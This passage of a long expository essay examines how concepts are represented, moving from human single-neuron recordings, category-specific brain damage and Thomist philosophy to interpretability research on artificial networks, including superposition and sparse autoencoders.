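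In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) observed neurons as 14 patients formed new associations between people and landmarks. They first looked for cells that responded to a person but not to a certain landmark, or to the landmark but not to the person. They then edited the person into a photograph of the landmark, and the patients learned which person had been at which landmark.

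One patient had a cell that fired about 13 times a second at a picture of a relative, but only about 4 times a second at the Eiffel Tower, which was no more than its background rate. After the patient saw a picture of the relative at the Eiffel Tower once and learned the connection, the cell fired about 8 times a second at the Eiffel Tower alone, while its average response to other landmarks fell slightly. Of 51 units that initially responded to a person or place, 21 came to respond to the person or place paired with it. Ison and colleagues would have expected two or three by chance. Only three of the 562 units that had responded to nothing at first came to respond specifically to a pair.

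The Eiffel Tower may have only reminded the patient of the relative. If so, the response to the tower should have come later, because being reminded takes time. Eight of the 21 units did respond later to the newly paired item than to the original, but the other 13 responded about as quickly to both.

The change also made these units less useful for telling the two things apart. A decoder using one of the 21 units could distinguish the original picture from its partner 72 per cent of the time before learning and 56 per cent afterwards (chance is 50). The patient's brain could still use other cells to tell them apart. Someone who had labelled this cell "relative" before the patient learned the pairing would have had to change the label afterwards.

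### Meaning, memory or association

*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* argues that concept cells respond to the concept rather than to visual details, because they also respond to written and spoken names. Patients can activate them just by thinking. In an experiment described in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which defends the idea of grandmother cells, patients saw two superimposed pictures, and the firing of four of their own cells controlled how visible each picture was. When told to think about one of the pictures, patients made it fully visible in 596 of 864 trials. The cells' firing must have depended on the patients' thoughts as well as on what the screen showed, though the patients may have controlled the firing by imagining the picture they wanted.

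Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, instead treat the cells as building blocks for memories of events. In their view, when you meet a friend in a café, cells for the friend and cells for the café become linked. Together they point to details stored elsewhere in the cortex, much as a library catalogue entry leads to a book. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, found some support for this. Concept cells fired more when patients saw a thing whose location they later remembered correctly.

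The case of the American patient H.M. is stronger evidence that the cells serve memory. Surgeons removed tissue from both of his medial temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterward he could no longer form new memories of events. But he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge, apart from subtle problems that researchers later traced to damage outside the medial temporal lobes. Some of his concept cells may have survived, but if people stored their concepts in these cells, he should still have lost a good part of what he knew.

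Another recent proposal is that some of these cells respond to visual features that several faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind it showed each picture only once and counted weak bursts of firing as responses. The responses also came more than 400 milliseconds after the picture, which they consider too late for visual perception. They describe a cell that responded to Mr. T, his written name and Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. Mr. T and Lundgren look nothing alike, but both played boxers who fought Stallone's character in the *Rocky* films.

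### Testing whether the responses change with context

Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, argue that hippocampal cells can stand for single remembered events. Such a cell should respond to a person in the story of that event, but not to the same person in a different story.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether context changes the responses of single neurons in nine patients. For each session they chose two people, at least one of whom had made a neuron respond, and wrote two stories about each. In 5 of the 21 sessions they used places instead of people. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu Falls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan, who compliments the narrator's colourful shirt. The patients heard or read the stories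 while looking at pictures of the time, the place, the person and what happened, and then retold each story from memory.

Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other, and only one of these responded differently in the two stories. The team could study 22 of the 33 while patients retold the stories, and none responded differently between the stories. A decoder using all the recorded units identified the person 84 per cent of the time as patients learned the stories, but it identified the story 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Both stories about a person used the same photograph, which might have kept the responses the same, but the patients did not see that photograph during the retelling.

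In rats and monkeys, unlike in humans, many hippocampal cells change their responses when the setting or the task changes. Rey and colleagues suggest that language may explain the difference, because it gives the human hippocampus information about what things mean as well as how they look.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, used questions as contexts. Each of 16 patients read a question such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?", saw two pictures one after the other, and chose the one that best answered the question. Each session used five questions and four pictures, and the researchers had picked the pictures because they set off neuronal responses.

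Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded differently to different pictures, and 524 of these showed no general effect of the question. One fired at a biscuit whatever the patient had to decide about it. Another 127 neurons depended on the question but not the picture, and 73 depended on both. Only 50 responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as one that responded to a train when the question was which image was brighter. So most of the cells that responded to a particular picture kept responding to it when the question changed.

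The two groups of cells seemed to work together. When a picture cell fired in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, question cells in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment, appeared during it and continued afterwards, as expected if the patients' brains had linked the pictures with the questions. But the evidence comes from only six sessions with four patients. According to the University of Bonn (2026), an important next step is to find out whether disrupting this interaction stops people from remembering the right thing or making the right choice.

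These experiments count against the idea that most of these cells stand for single events, but they do not settle whether the cells carry meaning or point to memories. A cell that points to memories of Jackie Chan could also respond the same way in every story about him. The biscuit cell meets one of Evans's requirements for a concept, because it was active in thoughts about a biscuit's size, its brightness and how much the patient liked it.

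### Whether there is a concept of Jennifer Aniston

In *Concepts Dualism and Human Intellect*, Oderberg denies that there are concepts of individuals. A zoo visitor can have the concept of a tiger, he says, but not a concept of Tigger the tiger, because concepts are forms and many things can share a form. He also holds that having a concept means understanding something. A historian who understands what a human being is can see that Socrates was one, but Oderberg thinks there is nothing further about Socrates to understand in the relevant sense. Recognising Socrates in the street, or thinking about him, would not mean having a concept of him.

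Oderberg argues that even a concept built from facts true only of Socrates, such as exactly when and where he came into existence, could have applied to another person. Someone else could have come into existence at that time and place instead.

Aquinas thought we know individuals mainly through the powers that have bodily organs, so the Aniston cell holds no concept on his account or on Oderberg's. At most, it helps to store a phantasm of Aniston.

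But seven of the units in the 2005 experiment responded to foods or to animals such as spiders, seals and horses. Oderberg accepts that there is a concept of a horse, so he can't dismiss these units in the same way. He could say that a unit that responds to several pictures of horses has only sorted them into a category, as the toy box sorts blocks. The recordings don't rule this out, because they don't show whether the units played any part in the patients' reasoning about horses.

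Many neuroscientists use "concept" in almost the opposite way. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes a concept cell as representing a concept however the picture or word that conveys it looks. On this reading, a cell that responds to Halle Berry's face, a drawing of her and her name carries a concept because the three have nothing visible in common, even though there is only one Halle Berry. People who take concepts to be mental representations can agree, since they count a symbol for one person, such as Sue's mental symbol for Dave, as a concept.

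Independence from any one picture or word can't be enough, though. After one patient's cell began to respond to the Eiffel Tower as well as to a relative, it was less tied to any particular picture, but the tower had not become another way of presenting the relative. The written name "Halle Berry" may also have activated the cell that responded to her face because the patient had learned to connect the two. The name differs from the Eiffel Tower in how people use it. The patient takes the name and the face to belong to one woman, and he will believe anything he learns about her by name to be true of the woman in the photograph. Recordings of a cell's responses to single pictures and words can't show that he uses the name this way.

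Oderberg's denial also makes it harder to defend his claim that people can reason only about universals that are in their minds. People reason about Socrates too, as when they conclude that he was mortal because he was human. If there is no concept of Socrates, something else must stand in for him, and a Thomist would say it is a phantasm in the brain. Oderberg then needs to explain why something in the brain couldn't also stand in for triangles when people reason about them.

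## How knowledge of categories is spread across the brain

Most of what people know about dogs and hammers applies to dogs and hammers in general. Neuropsychologists first learned how the brain organises this knowledge from patients who had lost part of it, sometimes a surprisingly specific part.

### Patients who lose one category

In 1984, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four people who had survived herpes encephalitis, a viral infection that often destroys tissue in the temporal lobes. One of them, J.B.R., could identify 90 per cent of pictures of man-made objects but only 6 per cent of pictures of living things. He had the same trouble with spoken words. He could explain that a compass tells you which direction you are going in, but he had no idea what a parrot was. Another patient could define a submarine but thought that a wasp was a bird.

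Some patients may have more trouble with animals because animals are harder to identify. Many look alike, and many are less familiar than everyday objects such as chairs. When later researchers used equally familiar pictures of animals and objects, some patients' trouble with animals shrank or disappeared. But the difficulty of identifying animals can't explain why other patients do better with animals than with objects. In 1991, Argye Hillis and Alfonso Caramazza reported on two people tested with the same pictures. One named animals well and most other things badly, while the other did worst with animals and vegetables.

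J.B.R.'s losses didn't exactly match the division between living and non-living things. He did badly with musical instruments and well with parts of the body. Warrington and Shallice suggested that he had lost a type of information rather than knowledge of a category. People tell leopards from tigers mainly by how they look, but they tell hammers from saws largely by what they are for. Someone who had lost information about looks would therefore do worse with animals than with tools.

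Martha Farah and James McClelland tested this in 1991 on a small artificial network. Volunteers first marked visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. They marked 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one in the definitions of living things, but only 1.4 in those of man-made objects. Farah and McClelland gave their network 60 units for visual properties and 20 for functional ones, and represented living things and objects using about the same proportions as in the definitions. When they disabled visual units, the network became much worse at naming living things than at naming objects, although it had no units specifically for living things. (The "Donkey Kong transistors" in the Atari chip were misleading in the same way.) The network also lost some of its information about what living things do, because the visual units had helped activate the functional ones.

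Some patients don't fit this explanation. In 1998, Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton described E.W., who after a stroke had trouble with animals but not with fruit and vegetables, which people also know largely by sight. She was as bad at judging other facts about animals as at judging how they look. Caramazza and Shelton proposed that the brain had evolved separate systems for animals and for plants, because our ancestors needed to recognise both quickly.

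### Properties and a hub

The neuroscientist Alex Martin developed the idea that the brain organises knowledge by property. In 1996, he and his colleagues scanned people while they named pictures of animals and tools. Naming tools produced more activity in a part of the left premotor cortex that is also active when people imagine moving their hands. Naming animals produced more activity in an area involved in the early stages of vision. On Martin's account, knowledge of an object's shape, colour, movement and use is located in or near the areas that perceive those properties or control the hands.

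The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou has a similar theory, which *Effects of Emotional Experience in Lexical Decision* explains with the example of a peach. Systems for sight, smell, taste and touch each store part of what a person knows about peaches, and the motor system stores how to pick one up and bite it. Thinking about how a peach tastes partly re-enacts the experience of tasting one. If the theory is right, the concept of a peach has several locations at once, and it shares each of them with other concepts.

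Activity in the motor system might still be a by-product. *Sound-Action Symbolism* describes a rival view that the brain represents every concept in a format not tied to any sense, and that activity then spreads to motor areas. The patients who could say what a hammer was for, despite lacking the motor activity, fit this view better than a strong version of Barsalou's.

The main evidence for this kind of format comes from semantic dementia. *Laterality of anterior temporal lobe repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Woollams, Lindley and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a progressive and selective loss of knowledge across all the senses, caused by shrinkage of the anterior (front) temporal lobes on both sides of the head. A patient may call a zebra a horse, and a year or two later call it only an animal. Patients can often copy a drawing of a duck, but some give the duck four legs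 if they have to draw it from memory a few seconds later. Yet in the early stages they can usually find their way around, remember what happened yesterday and solve visual puzzles.

Semantic dementia affects more than words. In a common test, patients see a picture of a pyramid and choose whether a palm tree or a pine tree goes with it, and those with semantic dementia do badly. Patients have more trouble with words when the left lobe has shrunk more. Woollams and colleagues report that these patients' ability to produce words declines faster than their ability to understand them, which researchers have attributed to the left lobe's stronger connections with areas that control speech.

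Matthew Lambon Ralph and his colleagues concluded that the anterior temporal lobes are a hub that binds together information about properties. On their account, the sensory and motor areas, which they call the spokes, hold this information, much as Martin thinks. A hub is useful because similarity in any one respect can be misleading. A pear is shaped more like a light bulb than a banana, so a system that grouped things by shape alone would put the pear with the bulb. By combining shape with taste, smell, use and what people say, the hub can learn that the pear belongs with the banana.

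The two accounts predict different effects of brain damage. If the brain has only areas for particular properties, damage to one of them should mostly affect the concepts that depend on that property, and no small area should be equally important to all concepts. If there is also a hub, damage to a property area should still affect some concepts more than others, but damage to the hub should affect every category.

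Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2010), in *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, tested this on healthy volunteers using magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt a brain area. Pulses to the anterior temporal lobe slowed the naming of both living things and man-made objects. Pulses to a part of the parietal lobe that helps guide the hands slowed only the naming of man-made objects. The hub account predicts this pattern. Jung and Lambon Ralph (2021), in *Enhancing vs. inhibiting semantic performance with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, cite other experiments in which disrupting the anterior temporal lobe made healthy people worse at tasks involving meaning.

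Martin and others doubted that semantic dementia revealed a hub, partly because the shrinkage often extends further back, into areas that process what things look like. The effects of the magnetic pulses are harder to explain this way. J.B.R. is also a puzzle, because herpes encephalitis damages the anterior temporal lobes too, yet often impairs knowledge of living things most. In 2007, Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggested that semantic dementia removes connections in the hub, whereas encephalitis distorts them. Distorting the connections in a simulated hub impaired knowledge of living things more, since animals have so many properties in common that their patterns are easily confused. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and makes the hub account harder to test, since damage to the hub may now impair knowledge of all categories alike or of living things most.

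Researchers can't easily check what the hub's cells do. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, recordings of single neurons in the human anterior temporal lobe are scarce. Most of the new recordings of word meaning come from the hippocampus, where surgeons more often place electrodes.

### One layout in two languages

A bilingual person knows that "dog" and "perro" mean the same thing. In *The tower that never fell*, Yan (2026) describes how a team at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas looked for the neural basis of this knowledge in four patients who had learned both English and Spanish by about age five. The patients listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts in each language, read short phrases aloud and talked with native speakers, while electrodes recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus.

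The team first looked for cells that responded in the same way to a word and its translation. Such a cell would, for example, fire a lot at both "friends" and "amigos", and hardly at all at "and" or "y". Only a handful in every hundred neurons did this. Most responded to one set of meanings in English and to an almost unrelated set in Spanish.

The two languages still shared what Yan calls a semantic geometry, or a layout of meaning. To measure it, researchers treat the cells' response to each word as a point in a space, like the points for triangles and squares in Buckner's networks. They then measure the distance between every pair of words, which gives 499,500 distances for a thousand words. They do the same for the translations and check whether pairs that are far apart in English are also far apart in Spanish.

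An example with two cells shows how the distances can match when the cells don't. The numbers are firing rates per second.

| Word | Cell A, English | Cell B, English | Cell A, Spanish | Cell B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog / perro | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| cat / gato | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| door / puerta | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

In English, cell A fires much more for the dog and the cat than for the door, so a researcher might call it an animal cell. In Spanish, cell A fires at about the same rate for all three, and cell B looks like the animal cell. But the distances between the points are the same in both languages, because the Spanish points are the English points rotated by 90 degrees. The dog is 2 units from the cat, and each animal is about 6.1 units from the door.

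*Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports something similar in the patients' neurons. The distances between words were preserved from one language to the other, and the same neurons produced both layouts, but along different directions. Yan suggests that this helps keep the languages from interfering with each other. The team also found the arrangement in mBERT, a language model trained on many languages, though spelling affected mBERT's arrangement more, so "universe" and "universo" were close partly because they share letters.

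Two related languages and four patients are a small sample, but *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (Gallant Lab, 2026) reports a similar result from brain scans of English-Chinese bilinguals. Their representations of meaning were largely the same in both languages, with finer differences that depended on which language they were reading.

A shared layout is a weaker finding than the abstract format that other researchers reported for hidden contexts, because a decoder fitted to one language may not work on the other. In the table, classifying a word as an animal when cell A fires more than 5 times a second works perfectly in English but misses the dog in Spanish. A brain area that used these two cells to recognise animals would need different connections for each language, or some way to undo the turn.

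### What a layout leaves out

We can't conclude that the layout is where the brain keeps the meaning of "dog", or even what all dogs have in common, because the distances alone don't determine which point is which. In the table, swapping the labels "dog" and "cat" would leave every distance the same. With thousands of words, most such swaps would change some of the distances, but the layout would still show only how the words are related to one another, not what any of them is about.

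Distances also leave out much of what people know. "Triangle" is presumably closer to "square" than to "galaxy", but one can't learn from this which figure has three sides. The distance from "dog" to "animal" is the same as the distance from "animal" to "dog", although all dogs are animals and not all animals are dogs. Treating concepts as regions rather than points, as Buckner suggested for Locke's general idea, would restore this asymmetry, because the region for dogs would lie inside the region for animals. But anyone can draw a boundary around a group of points, so the researchers would then have to show that the brain itself treats everything inside the boundary as one kind.

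The layout is also a type, as a word is, and can have many tokens. The same layout can occur in English and Spanish, in two patients, or in a patient and mBERT, so it has no single location. The team located one token of it in the hippocampus. Someone who thinks that concepts are representations can welcome this result, because it suggests how two people's concepts could match although their neurons don't. A Thomist can say that a layout of responses to words is still a set of particular responses, and the measurements don't show otherwise.

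Whether the neural layout counts as a layout of meaning depends on how researchers measure meaning. They usually compare neural distances with distances between words in a language model. In one set of hippocampal recordings, the neural distances matched those from models that give a word different coordinates in different sentences, but were inversely related to those from models that give each word one fixed position.

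### Words in context

One reason may be that the response to a word depends on the words before it. "Light", for example, means different things in "light bag" and "light switch". Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, recorded 356 neurons while ten patients listened to 47 minutes of stories from a radio programme. The response to a word reflected both its own meaning and a weighted sum of the meanings of the words before it. The weights correlated with those that the same method inferred from GPT-2, an early language model (0.23 on average), but the match was statistically significant for only 16 per cent of individual words.

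If the responses are sums, the part that comes from the word itself would recur from sentence to sentence, as expected of a concept that people can use in many thoughts. A sum alone doesn't preserve the order of a thought's parts, but the neurons also carried information about each word's position in its clause, which could help preserve it.

The evidence that the brain does this is weak. Neighbouring words in a story tend to be related. If a listener hears "nurse" after "doctor", the response to "nurse" will resemble the response to "doctor" even when the brain has added nothing from the earlier word. A review of an earlier version of the paper, in *Open reviews* (2026), raises this as its main concern and asks for stricter controls. Katlowitz and colleagues also warn that these links can produce false effects. In one check on a fifth of the data, the effect of context was no longer significant,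 which they attribute to the smaller sample.

The finding also seems to conflict with that of Rey and colleagues, whose cells responded to a person in the same way whichever story the person was in, but the two studies looked at different cells and words. Rey and colleagues studied cells that responded strongly to one person or place, and "Jackie Chan" means the same man at a waterfall as in a café. Katlowitz and colleagues looked for small shifts across all the neurons they recorded, in response to ordinary words whose meaning often changes with context. Yan and Hayden (2026) report that hippocampal neurons typically respond to many unrelated words, which makes them very unlike the cell that fired at Jennifer Aniston. They also report that responses match semantic distances better when researchers include more neurons. Both results are what we would expect from a distributed code.

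Neurons in the frontal and temporal cortex also respond to meaning. Another group recorded from these areas in eight patients during ordinary conversation. Activity just before the patients spoke predicted many properties of what they were about to say, according to NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026). Some neurons reflected the meanings and roles of particular words, while others reflected how phrases fitted together into sentences. MGRI Blog's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* (2026) adds that the signals came up to a second before a word, and that such neurons were widely scattered, with the strongest responses on the left. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* describes earlier recordings from people who were listening, in which some prefrontal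 neurons responded most strongly to particular domains of meaning. A decoder could use their activity to identify a word's domain, even in a story that was new to it.

None of these experiments shows that people need these neurons to have the concepts. People with damage to the hippocampus, such as H.M., keep most of their language and general knowledge, which is good reason to think that the neurons there aren't necessary. The hippocampus may still help in less obvious ways. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes an experiment in which patients recalling lists of words tended to group words with similar meanings, and a rhythm in the hippocampus may track how similar those meanings are.

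Baylor College of Medicine reports in *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* that the brain continues to process language under general anaesthesia. While anaesthetised patients listened to stories, activity in the hippocampus distinguished nouns from verbs and adjectives, and carried information about upcoming words. The researchers don't take this to mean that the patients understood the stories, as UA.News notes in *Word-prediction signals found in the hippocampus under anesthesia*. So a decoder can find information about words in a person's brain even when, as far as anyone can tell, the person isn't thinking about anything.

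### Whether semantic dementia counts against Aquinas

Semantic dementia seems to be better evidence about concepts, because patients lose what they knew. Aquinas expected brain injuries to stop people from thinking, since the intellect needs phantasms (sensory images), which depend on bodily organs. It is unclear whether he could have expected this loss of knowledge.

Aquinas could explain some of these findings. The patient who draws a duck with four legs can see well, but something is wrong with her image of a duck, and Aquinas put stored images in the brain. Showing her a real duck doesn't restore what she knew. On De Haan's reading, a phantasm usually includes what memory and the cogitative power contribute, so Aquinas could say that the disease has damaged those powers. If a phantasm were only a view of a thing, the duck in front of her should supply one. The properties in Martin's account,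 such as how a peach looks and tastes, are also close to what Aquinas thought a phantasm contained. Even the hub does a job like that of his inner senses, which combine what the outer senses provide.

Aquinas would have more trouble explaining the pattern of the loss. In simulations of the hub, properties that many animals share survive damage best, because learning about each animal has strengthened the same connections. Properties that set one animal apart disappear first. This explains why the zebra becomes a horse and then just an animal, and why the duck acquires four legs, since most familiar animals have four. Nothing in Aquinas's account of the intellect would have led anyone to predict the extra legs, though he could reasonably say that a blurred image is good enough for thinking about animals but not for thinking about zebras.

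The disease can also spare abstract knowledge. In 2001, Marinella Cappelletti and colleagues described a man with semantic dementia who could name hardly anything but still calculated well. Ten years earlier, Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues had described a woman who, after a stroke in another part of the brain, couldn't deal with numbers above four, although she could still talk and reason about other things. The two cases suggest that knowledge of numbers and knowledge of animals depend on different tissue. A Thomist might see in the man's case alone an intellect at work despite a failing brain, but Aquinas could also accept what the two cases suggest, if arithmetic needs different images from thinking about animals.

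His account does differ on what remains. On his mature view, once a woman has understood what a duck is, the intelligible species stays in her intellect, which the disease can't damage. Suppose doctors could regrow the lost tissue but not restore anything it had stored. If Aquinas is right, she might need to see a duck again to have an image to think with, but she should then understand at once what she used to understand about ducks. If the tissue stored her concept, she would have to learn it again, as a child does.

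Nobody can do this yet. Patients with semantic dementia can relearn some words by practising with pictures, but they often fail to apply a word to a different picture of the same kind of thing, and they tend to forget it again when they stop practising. One would expect this if the concept were gone, though Aquinas could again blame damage to the cogitative power.

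## Looking for concepts inside artificial neural networks

Neuroscientists work with a few hundred cells, a handful of patients and whatever damage a disease has caused. Researchers studying an artificial neural network can read the activity of every unit, switch any of them off, and rerun the network on the same sentence as often as they like. Even with this access, they have not found the concept of a triangle, which suggests that the search needs more than better instruments. They still disagree about where to look, and much of that disagreement is about what counts as a concept.

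In 2021, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* described a unit in CLIP, a program that matches pictures with text. The unit responds to pictures of a spider, the word "spider", and Spider-Man. OpenAI compared it with the Halle Berry cell, but Berry's face and name belong to one woman, whereas Spider-Man is not a spider. The unit might represent one broad concept, two concepts, or only an association between them, and we couldn't tell which even from a perfect recording of its activity.

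Most later work is on language models, which predict the next word of a text. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and each of its layers alters the list. A neuron in a layer computes a single number, its activity, from the list. It then multiplies a fixed pattern of numbers by that activity and adds the result to the list. Researchers can therefore interpret a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds.

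### What counts as a feature

Researchers who study these networks usually speak of features rather than concepts, and they define features in several ways. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a function that takes an input, such as a picture, and returns the probability that the concept applies to it. To interpret a neuron, a researcher records its activity on a set of test pictures and looks for the concept whose probabilities best match that activity.

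Concepts in this sense are categories. "Triangle" and "trilateral" give every figure the same score, so they are the same function, and no neuron could match one better than the other.

Yan and colleagues prove that, with enough test pictures, a close match between a neuron and a concept is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose a researcher tests a neuron against 1,000 candidate concepts using 10,000 randomly chosen pictures. For each concept, she counts how often the neuron is on when the concept applies and off when it doesn't. Their theorem implies at least a 95 per cent chance that all 1,000 results are within 2.3 percentage points of what she would get with unlimited pictures. The guarantee covers only the concepts on her list and pictures like the ones she used. For example, a neuron in a program that reads chest X-rays might seem to represent cloudy patches in the lungs when it actually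 responds to a particular hospital's markings.

The result also depends on how she measures the match. In one of their simulations, a rare concept applies to about 10 pictures in 10,000. The neuron fires for 9 of those and for 491 others, so it matches the concept on 9,508 pictures, or 95 per cent. But when it fires, the concept applies less than 2 per cent of the time, and a neuron that never fired would have matched on 9,990 pictures.

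Many researchers instead define a feature as a direction. Like Buckner, they treat the activity of all the units as a point in a space. They consider a feature more strongly present the further the point lies in that feature's direction. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a network with three neurons, whose average activities are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when it processes material about cats. The direction from zero to the point (0.8, 0, 0.35) is a candidate for the "cat" direction.

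Researchers look for such directions with probes, which are decoders fitted to labelled examples. To find a direction for cats, they must first decide which texts are about cats. Including texts about lions may produce a different direction, and the probe can't settle whether those texts belong. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes restricted to a few neurons to search for more than 100 features, all chosen beforehand.

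Under a third definition, a feature is a step in the algorithm the network carries out. Researchers can test whether the network uses such a step by swapping its internal states between inputs. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a fourth definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Suppose a small network takes figures with three, four, five or six corners as input and outputs whether the number of corners is odd. The activity of one unit equals the number of corners, and the rest of the network computes the output from that activity.

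If a feature is a way of scoring inputs, the unit carries the feature "triangle", because its activity is below 3.5 for triangles and above 3.5 for everything else. If a feature is a direction, the unit carries the number of corners. Treating "fewer corners" as the direction for "triangle" would make a square more triangular than a hexagon. If a feature is a step in the algorithm, the network has no feature for triangles, since it only counts corners and checks whether the total is odd. A much larger network might give each shape its own neuron, or it might count corners as the small one does. Studying the small network could not reveal which, although the question was what the small network represents.

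Directions can also mislead when a feature comes in degrees. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a network that represents a simulated car's position, but not along a straight line. When researchers moved the network's activity in a straight line between the states for two positions, its output became garbled on the way. Sometimes the line passed through the state for a third position, and the car jumped there.

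### Vehicles, contents and the right way to divide a network

Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "feature" for both a vehicle and its content, a double use that Williams and colleagues criticise. In the network that counts corners, the unit is the vehicle and the number of corners is its content. Separating the two lets researchers investigate what a model represents, for example whether it represents causes in the world or only patterns among words. They can also investigate whether the vehicles are single neurons or directions across many neurons.

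Seen this way, some of the definitions are compatible. Yan and colleagues define a kind of content, while people who say that features are directions are describing vehicles. But two researchers could agree that the unit is the vehicle and still disagree about whether it represents triangles.

Williams and colleagues also object to searching for one true way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can explain a reflex by the firing of nerve cells, and explain the firing by channels that open and close in the cells' membranes. Neither explanation is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does, so different purposes may need different divisions.

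This doesn't make all divisions equally good. Suppose a researcher calls the corner-counting unit a triangle detector. She will expect the network's answer to stay the same if she changes the unit's activity from 5 to 6, because neither a pentagon nor a hexagon is a triangle. But the answer will change from "odd" to "even".

A network's history may also favour one way of dividing it into parts. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) suggests looking for parts that training selects together, much as evolution selects the parts of an organ together. The suggestion is incomplete, and the author thinks researchers first need a clearer account of what the parts of a network's computation are.

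### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Early researchers on image networks hoped to find one neuron for each feature. In 2020, however, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geoffrey Hinton was already discussing possible causes of polysemanticity in the early 1980s, and a 2013 study of image networks found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

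The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Here is how two neurons could represent four things:

| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 4 |
| triangle | −4 | 3 |
| violin | −3 | −4 |
| justice | 4 | −3 |

Neuron 1 is hard to interpret alone because its activity is positive for both dogs and justice and negative for both triangles and violins. But the activities of the two neurons together show which subject is present. We can check for a dog by multiplying the first activity by 3 and the second by 4, adding the results, dividing by 25, and replacing any negative answer with 0. This gives 1 for the dog and 0 for the other three subjects. The same calculation works for each of the others, using the numbers in its own row.

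It even works for a dog and a triangle together. Their activities add up to −1 and 7, which gives 1 for the dog, 1 for the triangle and 0 for the rest. It fails for a dog and a violin, because their activities cancel out. This causes few errors if dogs and violins seldom appear together. Real networks may use directions that are only nearly at right angles, which makes room for many more features, but each feature then slightly disturbs the readings for others.

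Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, which requires more features than neurons. For example, a network with two neurons could represent only two features, dogs and triangles, with each neuron responding to both.

A researcher who has only recordings of the two neurons doesn't know the numbers in the table, but she can try to recover them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to turn each pair of activities into a longer list, here of four entries, and then to rebuild the pair from the list. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, the rebuilt activity is a weighted sum. Each entry has a fixed pattern, and its value sets how much of that pattern to add. Training also keeps most entries at 0. If the recorded activities are 3 and 4, the autoencoder can rebuild them from a single nonzero entry, whose pattern is the top row of the table.

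A researcher, or more often another language model, has to look at what activates an autoencoder's entry and choose a label such as "dog", because the training doesn't supply one. Someone therefore defines the concept after the search, rather than before it as with a probe.

Neuroscientists had already used similar methods. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a sparse code for natural images could explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. Anthropic (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

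Later, the labels began to look less reliable. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers had labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to seemingly unrelated text. Different teams also got different features from the same model.

The result also depends on how long a list the researcher chooses. In a longer list, an entry for dogs may split into entries for terriers and spaniels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes such splitting among the known problems, along with duplicate entries and entries that differ when training starts from different random numbers. If the length of the list helps determine whether "dog" is one feature or several, researchers can't use the autoencoder to count the network's concepts.

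### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers usually test an autoencoder by how well its labels predict its activity. A language model reads passages that activate an entry and writes a description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to judge which of the words highlighted in various passages activated the entry. If it usually gets this right, the entry receives a high score.

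Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters after replacing the parameters with random numbers. This erased everything the models had learned and left them useless at predicting text. Yet in the larger models, autoencoder entries scored about as well as entries from the trained versions. In the smallest, entries from the trained versions scored better.

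They also checked that the test could give a bad score. They ran a trained model but replaced its representation of each word with new random numbers every time the word appeared. Scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

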